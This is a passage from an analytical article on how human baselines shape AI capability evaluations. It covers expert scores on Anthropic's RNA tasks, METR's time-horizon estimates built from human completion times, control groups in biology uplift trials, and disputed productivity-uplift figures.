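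Even if the 57 people were a random sample of the right population, their scores would give only a rough estimate of its 75th percentile. Each participant would have a 75% chance of scoring below the true 75th percentile, so the number who did would average 57 × 0.75 = 42.75, with a standard deviation of √(57 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 3.27. A 95% range, 1.96 standard deviations to each side, runs from 36.3 to 49.2. The corresponding range for the true 75th percentile is from about the 36th-lowest score to the 49th-lowest, which are the 63rd and 86th percentiles of the group.

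Sampling noise matters less the further the model scores above the threshold. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's average on prediction exceeded the 90th percentile of the human scores, which is above the 49th person's score. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain why the model beat the 75th percentile on prediction. On design, Anthropic reports only that the model passed the 75th percentile and fell short of the best person, so its average could lie anywhere from the 43rd person's score to just below the 57th's. To calculate the tipping point in marks instead of ranks, a reader would need the individual scores, or at least a measure of how closely they cluster around the threshold.

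### How the models did

Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" on tasks of this kind. That conclusion depends on what counts as a top performer, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of these models passed its higher threshold, the best human result.

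That threshold is stricter than it looks because it compares a model's average over eight attempts with the best of 57 human results. The best human result probably reflects luck as well as skill, whereas luck largely cancels out in the model's average. A model as skilled as the best participant could therefore easily fail to pass.

The opposite problem arises when Anthropic singles out a model's best attempt. One attempt by Mythos 5 beat the best human design, one by Opus 5 beat the best person at predicting the highest-scoring sequences, and one by Mythos 5.1 beat the best person both at that and at prediction overall. Even if a model's attempts were no better than the participants' and varied just as much, the chance that at least one of eight would beat all 57 people would be 8 in 65, or 12%. With 24 attempts from three such models, the chance would be 24 in 81, or 30%, and it would be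 higher if beating everyone on any of several measures counted. An average above the 75th percentile is much better evidence, because a model no better than the participants would achieve it only about 3% of the time, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is exact.

Anthropic's charts can also make its models' results look slightly better than they were, because they omit attempts that scored below the human median. According to Anthropic, no Mythos Preview attempts scored below the median, but one by the older Opus 4.5 did.

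### New measures and conditions without a human equivalent

Starting with the Mythos 5 card in June, Anthropic reported two additional metrics: the accuracy of predictions for the top 5% of sequences, and the median score of all the sequences a participant designed. It had found that these showed the differences between recent models more clearly. They are less suitable for comparing models with people. A participant who expects a reward for the single best design has good reason to include risky ones, even if most of them fail and lower the median. Anthropic kept the human thresholds on the original metrics, partly because Dyno had "incentivized and evaluated" people on those, and set none for the new ones. Opus 5 beat the best person at predicting the highest-scoring sequences, but this was on a new metric, so it deserves less weight than a win on an original one would.

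Anthropic also added a condition in which a model starts with eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, together with their scores, and has 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens to improve on them. Anthropic states that this condition is "not directly comparable to the human baseline", because participants had no earlier attempts to learn from, and it leaves the human results out of the charts. The decision is sound, but it leaves the more realistic condition without a human score, since learning from previous results over a longer period is closer to real research than a two-hour exercise.

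A second task from Dyno has no human score. The model is given 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus and must estimate how likely each is to assemble properly. Anthropic's summary of its evaluations mentions "expert baselines" for this task, but according to the caption to the results, no human participant baseline is available. The baseline is a simple application of ESM-2, a published AI model trained on protein sequences. Every Anthropic model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards scored higher than this baseline.

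Nevertheless, Anthropic listed this task, but not the RNA task with its 57 participants, among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 abilities. It did so because Mythos 5 coped well with potentially misleading training data, while other models did worse when given it. This comparison between models may reveal better scientific judgement, but without human results it cannot show whether that judgement is as good as a specialist's.

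### Experts as judges

The evidence Anthropic gives that its models fall short of CB-2 comes mostly from experts who work with the model and then rate it. On the scale Anthropic uses, a 3 means the model's help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to consulting a world-leading expert. Anthropic would treat 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of possible CB-2 ability. For Mythos Preview, the median rating from more than a dozen experts was 2. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

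These ratings address the threshold more directly than a test score does, because the threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist. They also rely on each expert's own idea of what a specialist or a world leader would have contributed, a human baseline that nobody has measured. Those ideas, or the experts' experiences with the model, can differ widely. Anthropic reports that of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0, the score for help no better than textbooks and a simple web search.

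## Human completion times behind time-horizon estimates

An evaluator can measure a model by how long people need for the tasks it can do, instead of comparing scores. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it expects a model to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Because the horizon is based on human times, errors in those times cause errors in the horizon.

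### From timed attempts to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR gives each task to several people with relevant skills and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.
2. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for n times is the nth root of their product.
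3. If a task has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one, sometimes with an expert's help.
4. Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

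Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. The formula means that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If h is four hours and β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (an 80% chance), 1 to 1 on a four-hour task (50%) and 1 to 4 on a sixteen-hour task (20%). This model's 80% horizon would be one hour.

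The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR staff timed the shortest ones. Most of the longer ones come from a collection called HCAST, for which METR hired contractors. A few come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where people tried to get the best result they could. METR sets the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours and counts a model as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An error in the human baseline for these tasks would therefore make the pass mark wrong, but not the length.

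For the 2025 paper, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. Another passage gives 286 successes from about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, so between 38% and 49% of attempts didn't count. Not all of these were failures, since METR also excluded attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Of the 169 tasks, 148 had times from human attempts, and researchers estimated the other 21.

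### What dropping failures does

Suppose two people complete a task in 2 and 8 hours. The geometric mean of their times is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. A third person works for 8 hours and fails. If that person would have needed at least 8 hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times is at least ∛(2 × 8 × 8), or about 5 hours. By discarding the failure, METR would make the task look at least a fifth shorter than it is.

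The bias can be much larger if most people run out of time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100. METR mostly stopped attempts at about eight hours. If all times in each range are equally likely, the people who finish within eight hours have the same spread of times on both tasks, so both tasks would get a baseline of about 4 hours. The true geometric means are 4.8 and 39 hours.

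METR says it left out the failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues saw some people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. An attempt abandoned after ten minutes gives almost no information about how long the task takes. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can combine completed times with lower bounds from failed attempts, such as "more than 8 hours". METR accepts that this would increase its estimates of task length, and therefore of the models' time horizons.

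METR paid people bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others, and it encouraged them to drop tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. This keeps an expensive study affordable, but it makes people who happen to find a quick solution more likely to be the ones who finish.

### Which people the times represent

METR thinks its human times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the contractors came to each task without the background knowledge an employee has. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of real issues from METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The gap is probably smaller on the main suite, which METR designed to require little background, but a two-hour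 horizon is still best read as two hours of work by a new hire.

The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of people "exceedingly small" and biased. The complaint about size is fair, since most tasks have times from only a few successful attempts. The contractors may be too fast to represent typical programmers, but they are probably too slow for judging whether AI can replace research staff at a leading AI company. METR says that top engineers would beat them.

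Time-horizon estimates also depend on how human completion times are averaged. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours is 4 hours, for example, while the arithmetic mean is 5. METR uses geometric means and reports that switching to arithmetic means would raise its averages by about 25%. No single choice is correct, so a horizon from METR isn't comparable with one from an organisation that averages its times differently or recruits different people.

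### Estimated times

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, for which human times are the hardest to collect. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have expert values in place of measured times. In the 2025 paper, the share was 12%.

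According to the task contributor, nobody METR hired had completed the task, so the estimate of its length relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. METR paid both the contributor and the playtester more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor says they reported honestly, but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

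When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the projected date for AI to manage month-long tasks barely changed. One explanation is that METR had corrected for exaggerated reports. Another is that the models of the time failed nearly all of these tasks, so whether a task took 10 hours or 18 made little difference to the curve. The contributor warned that the second explanation would no longer hold once models began to complete these tasks.

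In a further test, the contributor kept only tasks that METR had never shared, and the projected date moved to mid-2039. METR researchers replied that this left 32 of 170 tasks and removed the very short ones, without which the oldest models have no measurable horizon. They calculated that this made the error bars on the trend 6.9 times as wide. After restoring the short tasks, the contributor corrected the date to mid-2030. The researchers agreed that more human completion times would be better, but said they had already spent over $150,000 collecting them.

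### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, because the curve depends only on the ratio h/t. The rate of growth would not change. An error that affects only the long tasks is different. It hardly changes the horizon of a weak model, which fails those tasks whatever their length, but it stretches the horizon of a strong one. Suppose that the best model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year:

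| Human times | Horizon at the start | Horizon a year later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |
| All twice too long | 30 minutes once corrected | 4 hours once corrected | 4 months |
| Only the long tasks twice too long | 1 hour | 4 hours once corrected | 6 months |

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. It argues that errors in human completion times barely affect this long-run trend because its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of more than 13 doublings. If the time estimates became gradually more exaggerated as tasks got longer, up to a factor of two for the longest, the true range would be one doubling smaller and the doubling time about 8% longer.

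The argument is weaker for the recent acceleration, which covers fewer doublings. On the January suite, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an increase of 2.4 doublings. If the long tasks were half as long as METR thinks, about two fifths of that growth could disappear. METR, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

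The January update shows how much the trend depends on the task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times of 26 others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty but doesn't separate out the effect of the revised human times.

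For long-range forecasts, an error in the growth rate of time horizons matters far more than an error in their current level. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

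Even if the human times are accurate, equal increases in the horizon may not be equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI models' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay regular for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

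### Strong models and the March 2026 correction

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if its suite has tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. No task is longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

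On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR explains that its software had penalized the squared slope (β²), which made every curve too shallow. When a model succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated strong models' horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models changed less because they had data on both sides of their horizons, which limited the penalty's effect.

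The correction was unrelated to human times, but METR also examined other weaknesses, including those times. It compared repeated attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with times that people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. By METR's model of the noise, averaging four successful attempts narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.6, but tasks with only an estimated time don't benefit from this averaging.

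This noise biases the estimates as well as making them less certain. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. METR therefore thinks that most of its longest tasks are shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, it added extra noise to the human times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to times with no noise. The table shows the result for Opus 4.6, along with other changes that METR tried.

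| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because giving the model credit for more successes lowers its horizon. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon. The figures for unpublished tasks are lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, which is public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

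METR considers the noise adjustment very uncertain. For leading models in general, the adjustment would lower time horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, capping all tasks at eight hours, lowers recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. METR's published intervals account for the choice of tasks and the variation between a model's attempts, but they omit this uncertainty because they treat the human times as exact.

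When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Longer tasks should make strong models measurable again, but people who will spend days or weeks on a timed attempt are harder to find, so the results are likely to depend even more on estimates. Some of the open-ended tasks need a different kind of baseline. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

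### Comparing models with human success rates

METR reports horizons at fixed success rates, regardless of how often people succeed, and people failed many of the tasks. An outside analyst fitted the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses to the human attempts. People's success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 98 minutes and to roughly 22% for tasks of 16 hours. GPT-5's horizon by METR's usual measure was 137 minutes at the time, so it was already ahead of the people who supplied the baseline.

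The analyst then redefined the horizon as the task length below which a model succeeds more often than people. This horizon was 269 minutes for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

This figure arises because the two curves are almost parallel. On a one-minute task, Opus 4.5's log-odds of success are about 0.7 higher than people's. That lead shrinks by only about 0.02 each time the task length doubles, so the curves meet only after almost 39 doublings. The analyst warned readers not to take the number literally, and noted METR's concern that the participants had too little incentive to persist.

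A second calculation assumed that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The model's lead then shrinks by about 0.14 with each doubling of task length, the curves meet after about five doublings, and Opus 4.5's horizon is 35.9 minutes. Changing this one assumption reduces that estimate by a factor of about 12 billion. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, falls from 440 minutes to 39.4 and overtakes Opus 4.5.

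METR's standard horizon doesn't have this instability, because it never divides by the difference between two nearly equal slopes. But it can't show whether a model is more reliable than a person on long tasks. The human data are too weak to settle that, since nobody knows how many of the failures came from lack of skill rather than lack of effort.

### Who reuses the human times

Many forecasts and economic models start from METR's figures. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's response to the January update, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and takes this pace to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses the horizons in its timelines model. METR points out that changing one parameter of that model, which sets how quickly horizon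 growth accelerates, can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050. Nguyen and Fithian say METR's plot has encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, following METR's warning. It gives ranges for the projected dates by resampling the models, and states that these ranges don't cover uncertainty in METR's tasks. A systematic error in the long human times could put the true date outside the range.

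*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the task lengths to estimate how research work divides into short and long tasks. It describes each length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task, although more than a quarter of the lengths are values from experts. The calculation weights tasks by length, so a 16-hour task counts as much as sixteen 1-hour tasks. The longest tasks therefore get the most weight, although they have the fewest measured times.

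Agreement between such projections is weaker evidence than it seems, because any error in METR's human completion times for long tasks affects every forecast that uses them.

### Converting speedups into hours

Anthropic's code-optimisation test also converts a model's result into human hours. It equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with forty. A 1.5-fold improvement therefore adds 32 hours, so a modest error in the conversion can change the hours a great deal.

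METR's horizon combines results from 228 tasks, so random errors in their human times partly cancel out. Anthropic's hour figures for this test depend on a single conversion, so any error in it carries over fully to those figures. If the conversion were as uncertain as METR's estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of 4, the forty-hour mark could easily represent anything from 10 to 160 hours. Mythos Preview, with a 399-fold speedup, passes the forty-hour mark unless a skilled person could beat that speedup in forty hours. Its speedup is a third more than Anthropic assumes a skilled person would reach in that time.

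METR made a similar conversion for another optimisation problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent delivers more improvement for the money than a person. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately asked an AI model, Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six AI models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

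METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and two interviews and an AI model's estimate are weak evidence for it. The 16 hours also include failed work, which the contributors say took up most of their time. METR's time horizon excludes failed attempts, so an hour of human work means something different in each measure.

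## Control groups in trials of AI assistance

Expert scores and completion times describe people who work without the model. Many of the threats developers worry about involve a person using the model, and evaluators study those threats with uplift trials, where the control group is the baseline.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit the kind of people the threat involves, such as novices or biologists with PhDs, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and materials, but only one gets the model. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

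The control group provides an estimate of how many assisted participants would have succeeded without the model. If 30% of the assisted participants succeed, the model may account for all of those successes or none of them, depending on whether 0% or 30% would have succeeded anyway. Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and an unusually hard task or a strict grader affects both groups. If the baseline is instead an expert score from another organisation, the experts may differ systematically from the assisted participants, and their task or grading may have been easier or harder.

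The control group must go without the model being tested, but the trial might allow it to use any other AI, only AI from before a certain date, or no AI at all. Each choice leads to a different measured uplift for the same model.

### Anthropic's virology protocol trial

In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol and graders counted the critical failures. Anthropic reports the results alongside those of an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. Participants in both trials had up to 16 hours, but the number of days they could spread them over differed.

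| Model | People with the model | Internet-only controls | Days allowed | Average critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 (shared) | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 (shared) | 3 | 4.3 |

Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures, a tenth of the maximum, as a sign of notable capability. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, and even the best single protocol had two. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the control group's results, no error in that group could change this finding. But for the same reason, the threshold doesn't measure uplift. Specialists who would average 1.5 failures on their own would meet it even if the model gave them no help.

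Anthropic also claims that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group. The only baseline for this claim is the six people in that control group, which leaves a lot of sampling noise. The system card's text gives averages for the assisted groups but not for the controls, so readers can't calculate from it how many failures the model prevented, or how large an error in the control average would erase the benefit.

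The control groups also matter for comparing the three models. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than people with the older Opus 4.5, which would be a surprising decline. Anthropic warns that different trial conditions may explain some of the differences, and the Opus 4.5 groups had an extra day. A fairer comparison would subtract each model's result from the average of its own controls. If the controls averaged 7.6 failures in the four-day trial and 8.6 in the three-day trial, for example, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would each have prevented an average of two failures.

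Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times. Those attempts averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the 4.3 averaged by people who worked with it. The biologists' knowledge seems to have added little, although five attempts are too few to be sure. If that is right, the assisted group's result mostly reflects the model's ability, while the uplift also depends on how capable the controls were.

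### A 2023 baseline measured in 2026

Anthropic wants a baseline of people with the tools of 2023, but a control group tested in 2026 uses the internet of 2026. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, and many pages are generated by AI models, so someone could follow an internet-only rule and still get help from AI. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't explain how it kept the control group from getting such help.

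Even without AI, the controls of 2026 should do somewhat better than those of 2023, because scientists have published three more years of papers and instructional videos. But people in 2023 already had AI models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. If evaluators block AI completely, their controls have less AI help than people had in 2023, and the measured uplift is too large for Anthropic's purpose. If controls manage to use newer AI, the measured uplift is too small. Evaluators could get closer to the intended baseline by giving the controls a model from 2023 and blocking all later ones.

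A simple formula gives the effect of leaks. Let B be the success rate without AI and D the true effect of using it. If a share a of the treated group and a share c of the controls in effect use AI, then:

- the treated group's success rate is B + aD
- the control group's success rate is B + cD
- the observed uplift is (a − c)D

Controls who get only part of the benefit of AI count as fractions of a user, so two who each get half the benefit count as one. Suppose the true effect is 20 percentage points, everyone in the treated group uses the model, and 40% of the controls use AI by this count. The trial would then show an uplift of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the researchers would need about 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.8 times as many people as if no controls used AI.

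| Controls who in effect use AI | Observed uplift | Participants needed, relative to a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 1 |
| 20% | 16 points | 1.6 |
| 40% | 12 points | 2.8 |
| 60% | 8 points | 6.3 |

A researcher who knew both shares could also divide the observed 12 points by 0.6 to recover the true effect of 20 points. This calculation assumes AI helps everyone equally. If the controls who break the rules are the ones with the most to gain, they will dilute the result more than the same number of typical controls would.

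AI use among controls shrinks the measured effect but doesn't create one, as long as the treated group uses more AI. If Anthropic's six controls did get help from AI, Mythos Preview probably helped more than the trial showed, and the finding that it helped still stands. AI use among controls is a bigger problem in a trial that finds no significant uplift, because a developer may take the result as reassurance.

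### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported no significant uplift. Its trial was much larger than Anthropic's and tested practical work instead of written plans. It assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to a group with AI models (77 people) or a group with only the internet (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants how to do them.

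The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 controls (6.6%).

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the controls and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual success rates differed from these assumptions. The task-level results for DNA assembly and virus production can be calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

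| Task | Controls, assumed | Controls, actual | AI group, assumed | AI group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumption for growing cells was almost exactly right, but the controls did far worse than expected on the other two tasks. In a companion survey, outside biology experts and people with a strong forecasting record also overestimated the results, predicting 12% for the controls and 27% for the AI group.

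With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large relative improvement. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Five people in the control group succeeded. For the difference to be significant under the researchers' statistical test, at least 13 people in the AI group would have had to succeed, which is more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

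The main result therefore rules out different effects depending on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for. As a ratio, the interval runs from about a quarter of the controls' success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models of mid-2025 evidently didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but they may have doubled a small chance of success.

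A trial can more easily detect differences in outcomes that more people reach. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the controls, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the groups may have differed in who kept attending. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The results probably reflect a modest benefit from AI that the main outcome was too rare to show.

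AI use among the controls probably does not explain the null result, because the researchers took more precautions than most. Participants could use only the study's laptops and phones. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including search engines' AI summaries. Controls could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate rooms, software recorded the sites and programs participants used, and the rules forbade controls from using AI for help at home.

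In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI during the study. Two had used it once, two had used it occasionally, and the other seven did not answer. In the worst case, all eleven of these got the full benefit of AI, which makes c in the dilution formula 14%. In the AI group, 75 of 77 people opened the tools at least once, so a is 97%. The observed effect would still be about 83% of the true one, and a true uplift of 21.6 points would have appeared as 18. Some controls may have lied in the survey, but only a great deal of hidden use could have concealed an effect that large.

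The formula treats opening the tools as benefiting from them, which is generous here because some people in the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image to them. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so low use isn't an obvious explanation for the result. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Imagined controls

Some estimates of uplift have no control group. In another of Anthropic's biology exercises, ten people with PhD-level training drew up plans with help from Mythos Preview, and outside experts judged both the plans and how much the model had contributed. To judge the model's contribution, the experts had to imagine what each person would have written without it.

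People aren't necessarily good at judging how much AI helps them. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the participants who had AI became less convinced that it did.

Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain among its technical staff also relies on an imagined control, a job without AI. The figure matters for the threshold on automated AI research, but Anthropic argued that such a gain would not come close to doubling the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

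Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the figure and the argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, objects that Anthropic published neither the survey question nor how long people spent answering it. "Productivity uplift" could refer to several different quantities:

- how much slower the staff would have been if they had done last week's work without AI
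- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to make the company equally productive
- how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to be equally productive

The two definitions can give very different answers. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish in one week what would otherwise have taken four, but half of that work is extras that add little and that she would otherwise have skipped. AI has made her four times as fast by the first definition, but closer to twice as fast by the second. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the second figure is about 1.55 at Anthropic.

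Redwood Research uses a simple model to convert this number into overall progress. It assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, and that research speeds up less than proportionally when people work faster but have the same computing power for experiments. If L is the factor by which people speed up, then:

overall speedup = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

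A true fourfold staff speedup would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. In the model, progress doubles at a staff speedup of 5.3, far below the roughly 40 that Anthropic's statement implies. A speedup of 1.55 would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold speedup of the staff would multiply the pace of progress by 1.3 to 2.1, so the result could fall on either side of the threshold. Part of the disagreement may also be about definitions, because Anthropic allows for research becoming harder over time, whereas Redwood Research's formula covers only the immediate speedup. Still, it makes a large difference whether the staff imagined doing last week's tasks without AI or a whole company without AI,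 and Anthropic could settle which it was by publishing the question it asked them.

The wording of the question affects the answers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Two of the value questions got different answers, although METR had designed them to give equivalent ones.

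METR considers value the better measure, since people use AI for tasks that would have been slow without it but don't matter much, such as making an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed, and value lagged behind speed by the same proportion as in METR's survey, their fourfold gain would correspond to producing 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. That is only a rough guide, because METR's sample was far from representative, with only about 2% of the people it emailed responding.

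Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the organisation's earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. METR recommends that AI companies carefully define the gain they want to measure and ask managers or productivity researchers to estimate it, rather than asking individual employees about themselves.

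### METR's trials with software developers

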